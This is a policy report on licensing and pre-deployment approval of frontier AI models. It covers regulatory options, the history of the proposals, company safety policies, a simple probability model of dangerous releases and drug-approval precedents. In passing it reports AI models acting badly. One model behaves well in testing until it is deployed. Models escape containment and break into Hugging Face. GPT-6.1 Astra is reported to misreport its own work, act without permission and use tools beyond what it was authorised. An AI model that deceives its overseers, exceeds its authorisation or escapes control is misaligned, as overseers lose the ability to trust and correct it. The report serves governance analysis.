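# Licensing and pre-deployment approval of frontier AI models

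## What licensing and approval before release mean

Licensing and pre-deployment approval are two ways for a government to control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models before anyone uses them. A license is permission a developer needs before carrying out a specified activity, such as training or releasing these models. Model approval is a public authority's decision to let a developer release or use a particular model. Drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and builders of nuclear reactors already work under rules of this kind. Many of the AI proposals are based on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell.

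### The models and the danger

The proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and other data, and the models gain abilities in many subjects, including some that nobody planned. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. The word "could" matters when drafting a law because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before knowing whether they are dangerous. A statute also needs a measurable criterion. California's statute uses computing power, and defines a frontier model as one whose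 training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026).

Some of the danger comes from malicious users, and some from the model's own behavior. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers shape a model's behavior through training rather than writing it line by line, and the training may instill something other than what they wanted without their noticing. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought it was unclear whether models would tend to deceive people, but rash to dismiss the possibility. California's law now requires developers to report incidents in which their own model deceives them to get around safety controls.

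Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can offer the model to the public as a chatbot, sell access to companies that build products on it, or restrict it to a few customers. The developer can also keep the model in-house for its own work. This internal use can begin long before any release, and a rule that covers only sales to the public does not apply to it.

A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can run and modify it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it or switch it off after discovering a problem. Nobody can recall copies of published weights, so the decision before release matters most for open-weight models.

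### From voluntary tests to a license

Governments have milder tools than a license, and people in the debate often fail to distinguish them. The weakest is voluntary testing, in which a developer chooses to let a public body examine a model and nobody is obliged to act on a bad result. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has entered such agreements, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks.

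Notification rules require developers to disclose information. Under California's law, a large developer does not need the state's consent to release a new frontier model, but it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before deploying it. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

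Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list before a specified activity begins. The authority checks that the filing is complete but does not judge safety. Anderljung and colleagues want registration and reporting mainly so that regulators can see what companies are developing.

In a conformity assessment, the developer has to show that its product meets a published standard, either through its own checks or by hiring an outside assessor. It may never have to convince a public official. The European Union relies on this method for high-risk uses of AI.

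An emergency stop power lets an authority suspend a model already in development or use, even if the developer needed no permission to begin. How useful the power is depends on what the authority must prove and to whom. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under a federal bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

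Under model approval, a developer may not release a model until the authority agrees. The authority can attach conditions to its approval. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving algorithm that an agency approves for highway use only, with legal sanctions for anyone who uses it elsewhere.

A developer license applies to a firm and its activity, and can cover training as well as release. Withdrawing a license shuts down a line of business, while refusing an approval stops one product. But a license may be weaker in one respect, because a firm that holds one could release model after model without further permission unless the license also requires approval for each. Policymakers have to decide on licensing and approval separately, and may well want both.

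| Form of control | Who has to prove what | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer may release |
| Notification | The developer supplies information; the authority must prove a breach to punish one | The developer may release once it has filed |
| Registration | The developer shows that its filing is complete | The developer may usually proceed |
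| Conformity assessment | The developer shows, to itself or an assessor, that the model meets the standard | The developer may release after the assessment |
| Emergency stop power | The authority shows that the model is dangerous enough to stop | The model stays in use |
| Model approval | The developer shows the authority that the model is safe enough | The ban on release continues, unless the law provides for deemed approval |
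| Developer license | The applicant shows that it is fit to carry out the activity; to withdraw a license, the authority usually has to show cause | A newcomer may not start; a license holder may carry on |

Deemed approval is a rule that lets a developer release a product if the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed agency will miss deadlines, and each time it does, an approval regime with this rule works like a notification regime.

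### Why the tests and the veto need each other

In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard University (2024) call an FDA-style regime "approval regulation". Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before some further activity, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead with all or part of that activity.

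Like many other government restrictions on market entry, a veto without required tests produces no information about the product, so officials must rely on the firm's reputation or on guesswork. If the government requires tests but has no veto, the developer still decides whether to release the model. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on approval. Under that order alone, a developer could have reported an alarming result and released the model anyway.

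When one regulator holds both powers, each makes the other more effective. An agency that must base its decision on a firm's data has good reason to check how the firm produced them. It can also refuse an application that rests on poor tests, which makes its testing rules enforceable, unlike voluntary guidelines.

Approval also changes the firm's incentives. Suppose a developer would release a model once it was 90 percent confident that the model was safe, and the regulator requires 99 percent. The developer would otherwise stop testing at 90 percent, but the regulator's veto forces it to either pay for tests that might close the gap or give up the release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore attribute the main cost of approval to the experiments that come before the decision. They also describe a longer-term incentive from the drug industry, where profits depend on a stream of new products. Companies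 there have reason to behave well because they will need the same agency's approval again.

Control over market entry also works differently from a fine. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts drug companies, which can't sell a drug without the regulator's approval, with wealthy technology firms, which can budget for fines. California's figures fit that description. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and its law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

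Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the economic models behind the argument assume the regulator can observe every experiment the firm conducts. An AI regulator might see only some of the tests, or see all of them and still miss a danger they don't reveal. Drug regulators know in advance most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure it in large samples, but nobody has comparable indicators for catastrophic risks from AI. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, though they leave open that experience and better tests could create them.

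### Where the AI proposals came from

The idea predates the current generation of chatbots. In March 2016 Andrew Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer expressing his own views, published a blog post titled *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016), which drew on a working paper on the same subject. It opened with a collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus, where Google's engineers were unsure how much the car was to blame. In the full article, published in a law review the next year, Tutt argued that lawsuits would be a poor way to deal with harm from machine learning, because the law has no settled idea of what negligence means for an algorithm, the cause of an error can be almost impossible to trace, and several companies may have contributed to the product.

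Tutt proposed a federal agency that could set standards, require disclosure and, for the most complex and dangerous algorithms, require approval before sale. To get approval, a company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that it had taken satisfactory measures against misuse. Most algorithms would not be reviewed. Tutt's examples were products with a definite job, such as driving a car or screening job applicants, and the phrase "intended use" fits them far better than it fits a general-purpose model.

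OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he wanted an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can replicate itself and escape its developer's control. He said he had far more powerful future systems in mind and did not think the models available then needed such a scheme.

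Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked the senators for an FDA-like review before any wide release. A developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Marcus wanted it to show that the benefits outweighed the harms, and wanted outside scientists to examine it. He also called for an agency that could recall products after release. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She saw no need for a new agency and preferred regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license.

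In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft gave a fuller rationale for the idea. They argued that self-regulation would probably fall short because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly once someone has released or stolen them. They set out two options for enforcement, without choosing between them: a supervisory authority that identifies and punishes breaches, or licenses for deployment and potentially for development. They also warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

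Two months later Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the May hearing, published a framework for legislation, which Congress did not enact. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would have licensed developers of sophisticated general-purpose models on condition that they tested models before deployment, managed risks and reported incidents.

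### Supporters and critics

Carpenter and Ezell list Microsoft, the Future of Life Institute and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation among those who proposed licensing for development, deployment or large data centers. Connor Dunlop, speaking in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, values approval because it gives a regulator a fixed point, before a risk spreads, to learn what the developer knows. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that the US government seriously consider approval regulation, but only after preparatory steps. The decisive point in *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 Common Dreams commentary, is that liability and insurance assume someone can pay for harm afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe. Altman is no longer a dependable supporter of licensing, and Fortune (2025) judged his Senate testimony of May 2025 "worlds away"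 from what he had said two years earlier.

R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* opposes both licensing and approval before sale. Other libertarian writers hold that self-regulation and ordinary liability law can deal with the harms. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that delay would hold back benefits across the economy, and that start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large firms, could not survive it. The AI Now Institute, somewhere between supporters and opponents, takes the case for an independent agency seriously but warns of "check-box certification" and of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

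### The law in December 2026

No US federal law requires developers to obtain a license or approval for a frontier model. In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering mandatory clearance for certain models, which its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to FDA review. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme and, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026), expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes several bipartisan bills that would require testing before deployment or allow the suspension of dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. States have imposed disclosure, reporting and audit requirements. California's act has applied since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. New York's act, which legislators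 modeled on California's, takes effect in January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The European Union and China both have binding rules, and China's are closer to requiring approval before release. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a group of business leaders has since called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A Republican still holds the White House, however, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the scope and the timing of any new law as uncertain.

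## Which routes to a dangerous release a license can close

A dangerous model can reach users by two routes. On the undetected route, nobody finds the danger, and the developer releases the model in good faith. On the accepted-risk route, the people who decide on the release know of the danger, or have strong signs of it, and go ahead anyway. When the developer has found the danger and must disclose its results, the regulator has to read them and be willing to refuse approval, but on the undetected route it has to find a danger that the developer missed.

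### Why a developer might release a dangerous model

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the decision to release one kind of dangerous model, a misaligned one that would seek power over people once in use. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins with a reason to doubt that anyone would release such a model. A technology that is hard to make safe need not hurt many people, because they may decide not to use it. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, few people would fly. Companies also lose money when their products fail. Carlsmith puts the direct cost of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in canceled orders.

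He says it might happen anyway because of what the decision-makers believe about the model and what they stand to gain or lose by releasing it.

Developers can wrongly believe a model is safe for ordinary reasons. They may have tested too little, or customers may use the model in situations that the tests did not cover. Unlike a plane or a reactor, a sufficiently capable misaligned model could also work out that good behavior in testing leads to deployment, and behave well until then. Carlsmith argues that a clean record on every test, including tests for deception, may therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than a developer would like, though he does not claim that people will be fooled. He also expects developers to hold back models that are obviously useless or disobedient, so the models that come up for release will be useful and will have done well in testing. A regulator would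 be looking at the same selection of models, which is one reason to expect it to find little that the developer missed.

The possible gains include profit, prestige, cures for diseases, and keeping up with a competitor or beating it to release. Several of these can still motivate a developer who knows a model is misaligned, because the model can earn money or solve problems for a while, and the developer may expect to contain any harm. Carlsmith imagines laboratory chimpanzees, engineered to be smarter than people, that will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. He thinks that once a pandemic started, the pressure to use them would be strong even if everyone knew there were risks.

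The people who decide whether to release a model also bear only part of the harm it might cause. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where each emitter keeps the benefit of its own emissions but shares the damage with everyone else. A single release may add little to the total risk, so it can be rational for a company and still bad for society. Competition makes this worse because time spent on safety is time not spent on making a model more capable. A developer that cuts corners puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, which in turn puts more pressure on it. With more developers, it is also more likely that at least one is overconfident or reckless.

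Carlsmith does not treat a race to the bottom on safety as inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, but their industry has not raced to the bottom, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability keep standards up. If regulation is a large part of the reason, a license might keep standards up in AI too.

One case fits neither route. A model can break out of its test environment without anyone deciding to release it, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A veto on release could not have prevented that, and a license could have helped only if it had also covered training and testing.

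### Anthropic's policy change on pausing

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a commitment meant to keep it off the accepted-risk route. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules it had followed since September 2023, more dangerous capabilities called for stricter safeguards, and the company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, replaced that commitment with one that depends on what Anthropic's rivals do.

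Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

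An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would still hold back a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in the situation that worries Carlsmith, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

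In that situation, the policy instead allows Anthropic to find that the risk from the industry's systems is high and to go ahead partly because other developers would impose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then publish its reasoning, including how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, and get explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. This is more openness than the law requires, but it is also a written procedure for taking the accepted-risk route.

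Commentators disagree about how much really changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by governance researchers whose first reaction was "rather negative", stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outside observers nevertheless saw a broken promise, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments can be relied on. The insider's defense rather supports the skeptics on this point, because a promise the company may withdraw gives the least protection when rivals race ahead, which is when the temptation to release is greatest.

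Another reason for the change complicates the division into two routes. In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its test results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

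A developer that releases a model on ambiguous evidence like this has seen a possible danger but doesn't know whether it is real. Where no license is required, the developer may release the model unless it convinces itself that the danger is real. Model approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator can refuse a model because the result is ambiguous. Anthropic said that in such cases it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

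The company itself would prefer rules that bind everyone. It wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. This would be a form of approval regulation if those third parties were public authorities with a veto.

Anthropic later acted more cautiously than the policy required. In an April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. On November 30, eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, from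 November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the six-week delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular risk. So a developer can pause without a law requiring it, but the same executives can end the pause when they choose.

### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had shown more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorized.

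Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek news site's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives the most detailed account. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up too easily at an obstacle. The new model was less lazy but did not meet the company's standard for safety and alignment. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched new models in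 the past.

OpenAI detected the problem and held back without a regulator's involvement, at some commercial cost. Developers will not necessarily do the same every time. A model that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly matched the interest of safety. A company would not have that commercial incentive to address a danger its customers would never notice, such as a model's ability to help a few of them make a weapon. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it had other new models to sell, having added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

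The restraint was also temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on November 17. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes a document from the next day in which OpenAI referred to GPT-6.1 Astra as postponed to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. The decision also concerned release to users. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too but had "an extremely high bar" when it shipped them, which leaves room for a lower bar for internal use.

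OpenAI had made a different choice about GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first model it planned to release that reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, because the model can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI limited the release and strengthened the protections against harmful use. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use, a kind of license that a company issues to itself. Releasing the model may have been reasonable if the protections hold, but if they fail, it will have been a case of the accepted-risk route, because OpenAI knew about the capability and judged that it could manage the danger. An outside regulator would have had plenty of evidence and would have had to decide whether OpenAI's judgment was good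 enough.

### Putting numbers on the two routes

A simple calculation shows how differently a license affects the two routes. It is this report's own illustration. Nobody has measured these chances, and other values would give other results. Take a model that is in fact dangerous, and let:

- **s** be the chance that the developer detects the danger;
- **a** be the chance that the developer goes ahead anyway after detecting it;
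- **r** be the chance that the regulator finds a danger the developer missed;
- **b** be the chance that the regulator approves the model despite evidence of danger.

Without a license, the chance of release is

(1 − s) + s·a

The chance that a dangerous model is released by the undetected route is 1 − s, and the chance by the accepted-risk route is s·a. If the developer detects half of all dangers (s = 0.5) and releases the model anyway in 60 percent of those cases (a = 0.6), the total chance of release is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80.

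Now add a license, and suppose the developer discloses everything it knows. The chance becomes

(1 − s)(1 − r(1 − b)) + s·a·b

If the developer misses a danger, the license stops the release only if the regulator finds the danger and refuses approval. The chance of this is r(1 − b), where r is the chance that the regulator finds the danger and b is the chance that it grants approval despite knowing about it. If the developer detects the danger, the model is released only if the developer applies anyway and the regulator approves it. Suppose r is 0.1, because the regulator relies on much the same tests as the developer, and b is 0.2. The chance of a dangerous release then falls to 0.46 + 0.06 = 0.52, where the first term is for undetected dangers and the second for detected ones.

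The license has removed 0.28, and 0.24 of that is on the accepted-risk route. The undetected route has hardly changed, from 0.50 to 0.46. The reason is visible in the formula for the reduction:

(1 − b) × [(1 − s)·r + s·a]

The first factor is the regulator's willingness to refuse. The term in brackets is the chance that the regulator has evidence of danger, either because it found the evidence itself or because the developer found it and applied anyway. With s at 0.5, the license would stop more dangerous releases on the undetected route than on the accepted-risk route only if r were larger than a, meaning that the regulator was more likely to find a danger the developer had missed than the developer was to try to release a model it knew to be dangerous.

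The next table varies one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Case | Undetected route | Accepted-risk route | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| License, full disclosure | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Regulator never approves against the evidence (b = 0) | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Regulator finds half of what the developer missed (r = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
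| Compliant regulator (b = 0.8) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Developer conceals its findings | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 30 percent of dangerous models bypass the gate | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Compliant regulator, concealment and 30 percent bypass together | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

A compliant regulator, such as one under political or commercial pressure to approve, removes three-quarters of the license's benefit. Concealment by developers does about as much damage, because the regulator then has to find known dangers by itself, with the same 10 percent chance it has of finding unknown ones. A designer who can get only a few things into a statute should therefore want a duty to disclose test results, with serious penalties for hiding them, at least as much as the veto itself. With all three faults at once, the license lowers the chance of a dangerous release by only about one percentage point.

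Even if the regulator never gives way, 0.45 remains, all of it on the undetected route. Only better detection by the developer or the regulator can reduce it.

The value of a license also depends on how often developers detect dangers and how often they go ahead anyway. If they behave as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and go ahead in only 10 percent of the cases they detect, a license reduces the chance of a dangerous release from 0.55 to 0.47. If they are as willing to go ahead as in the main example but detect 90 percent of dangers, it reduces the chance from 0.64 to 0.20. The case for a license is therefore much stronger if companies knowingly release dangerous models than if they act responsibly but have poor tests.

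Carlsmith's point about the number of developers applies here too. Suppose three developers each have a dangerous model, and a license cuts the chance of release for each model from 0.80 to 0.52. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one model is released falls only from above 0.99 to about 0.89. If a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe, the license therefore reduces the risk by less than the figures for each model suggest. In practice the cases would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and one regulator would judge them all. A mistake in the regulator's tests would then let through several dangerous models at once.

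The calculation omits the safe models that a regulator would delay or refuse, so it cannot show whether a license does more good than harm. It also uses the same value of b for both routes, although a regulator would probably find it easier to refuse a model based on the developer's own results than on a suspicion that the developer disputes. Finally, it holds s and a fixed, although a license would almost certainly change both.

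### How a license would change the developer's own behavior

In the hopeful case, developers would test more to meet the regulator's stricter standard, as Carpenter and Ezell argue. In the model, if the license raised s from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of release would fall from 0.52 to 0.36. Without a license, the same increase would lower it only half as much, from 0.80 to 0.72, because developers would still release most of the dangerous models they found.

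There is some evidence that a gate changes what a developer does. Anthropic says that its old policy worked as an "internal forcing function". To meet its own conditions for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, it developed better classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), and it put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment of a gate it built for itself. But it suggests that a license could also reduce the number of dangerous models that developers bring to the regulator, a benefit the calculation omits.

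A license can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. Without a license, a developer that detects a danger still releases the model 60 percent of the time. With a license and full disclosure, the figure is 12 percent, so a developer that badly wants to release has a reason not to look. If that pushed s below 0.15, a dangerous model would be more likely to be released with the license than without it, even with a regulator that refuses 80 percent of the time.

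A developer could understate a model's capabilities without lying. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before answering. The company disclosed this and judged the risk of having underestimated its models to be low. Another developer could leave out the same techniques on purpose and submit a report in which every number was true. A disclosure rule would not prevent this, because the developer would have no stronger results to disclose. The regulator has to specify how thorough the elicitation must be or do some of the testing itself.

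A license could also make developers less willing to go ahead with a dangerous release, by removing the fear that a rival will. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this argument in an essay of November 30, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarizes. They wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive calls the race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, though he thinks companies can partly counteract it by showing that responsible practices are possible. All three men have an interest in rules that also slow their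 competitors, so their support does not prove that the rules would work. But it is consistent with what Anthropic said in February, when it gave the behavior of others as its reason for not binding itself.

In the model, this effect is modest when everything else works. If a halves from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of release falls only from 0.52 to 0.49, because the regulator was already stopping most of those models. Where developers conceal their findings, the same change lowers it from 0.74 to 0.60. A developer's restraint therefore reduces the chance of release most where enforcement is weak, which is also where the developer has the least reason to believe that its rivals are complying.

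False reassurance would raise a instead. A license lets developers share responsibility for a release with the regulator. They can tell themselves that the regulator will stop a model if it is really dangerous, and submit models they would otherwise have held back. Suppose a developer defers to the regulator completely and applies for approval every time (a = 1). With a regulator that refuses 80 percent of the time, the chance of release rises only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.56. With the compliant regulator (b = 0.8), it rises from 0.73 to 0.89, which is worse than having no license. With that regulator, the license does net harm once a passes about 0.78.

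## How drugs, aircraft and reactors are approved

How well a regulator finds dangers, and how willing it is to refuse approval, depends partly on its procedure. People in the AI debate usually have one of three American procedures in mind: the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) for drugs, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) for aircraft, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) for reactors. In all three, the applicant bears the burden of proof. But the agencies approve different kinds of products on different evidence, and a rule that works well for drugs may make little sense for frontier models.

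### Drugs

Until 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after filing with the FDA unless the agency objected (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*). This was a form of deemed approval. Companies also routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients.

In 1960 Frances Kelsey joined the FDA as one of a handful of medical officers, and one of her first assignments was to review an application for thalidomide, a sedative already approved in Canada and 20 European and African countries. Doctors there widely prescribed it for morning sickness. Kelsey thought the safety data were inadequate. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she kept asking for scientifically reliable evidence as the company repeatedly sent what it believed was proof. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which turned out to have affected thousands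 of babies. The drug had not gone on sale in the United States.

Kelsey refused the thalidomide application because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. She did not know that it caused birth defects. A regulator can therefore sometimes block a dangerous product without finding the danger, which the calculation in the previous section left out. But this works only when the evidence is visibly poor, and a misaligned model that behaved well in every test would produce evidence that looked good. A regulator that refuses whenever the evidence is thin will also delay many safe products.

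The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide did not protect everyone. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 American patients had taken the drug by 1962, in what amounted to an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA controlled sales but had little control over experiments. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap for internal use and for trials with selected customers.

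Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stronger drug regulation since before the thalidomide scandal, with little success. News of the scandal revived his bill, which became law in October 1962 as the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. The law ended the automatic approval of drugs when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.

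The law also required proof that a drug works, while the old law had required only proof of safety. The new standard applied to drugs already on sale, including Lutrexin, which was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973). The FDA had allowed Lutrexin on the market under the old law despite finding the company's studies too poorly controlled to support its claims. After 1962 an expert panel judged the evidence of effectiveness insufficient, and the agency moved to withdraw approval. A licensing law for AI would raise the same question of whether new standards should apply to models already in use when it took effect.

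Today, a company with a new drug first runs laboratory and animal tests, then files for permission to test it on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), trials may start 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The Code's *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. At this stage, when few people are at risk, trials can therefore still go ahead without the FDA's explicit approval. The FDA has acknowledged that the 30-day rule gives its reviewers little time to decide.

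Human trials then expose more people at each stage:

- In Phase I, researchers adjust the dose to learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. According to the FDA, about 70 percent of drugs go on to the next phase.
- In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take the drug for several months to two years. Researchers collect more safety data and use the results to design the larger trials. MedShadow, a website about drug side effects, reports that 33 percent of drugs move on.
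- In Phase III, 300 to 3,000 patients take part for one to four years, to find out whether the drug benefits the people it is meant for and what adverse reactions it causes.

On these figures, fewer than a quarter of the drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III. Most failures happen before the developer applies to the FDA for approval.

The application contains the results of all this testing, and the 1962 law lists the grounds on which the agency must reject it. The agency must refuse approval if the company has not tested safety "by all methods reasonably applicable", or if the results show that the drug is unsafe. It must also refuse if the results fail to show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. Anthropic's ambiguous results on biological risk would have counted against approval under this standard.

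The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* explains that controls are needed because patients may improve on their own, respond to a placebo, or seem better to an observer who hopes they are. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA has traditionally asked for at least two such trials, though it often accepts fewer and shorter ones under faster approval pathways. A company that is refused approval can appeal to a federal court within 60 days.

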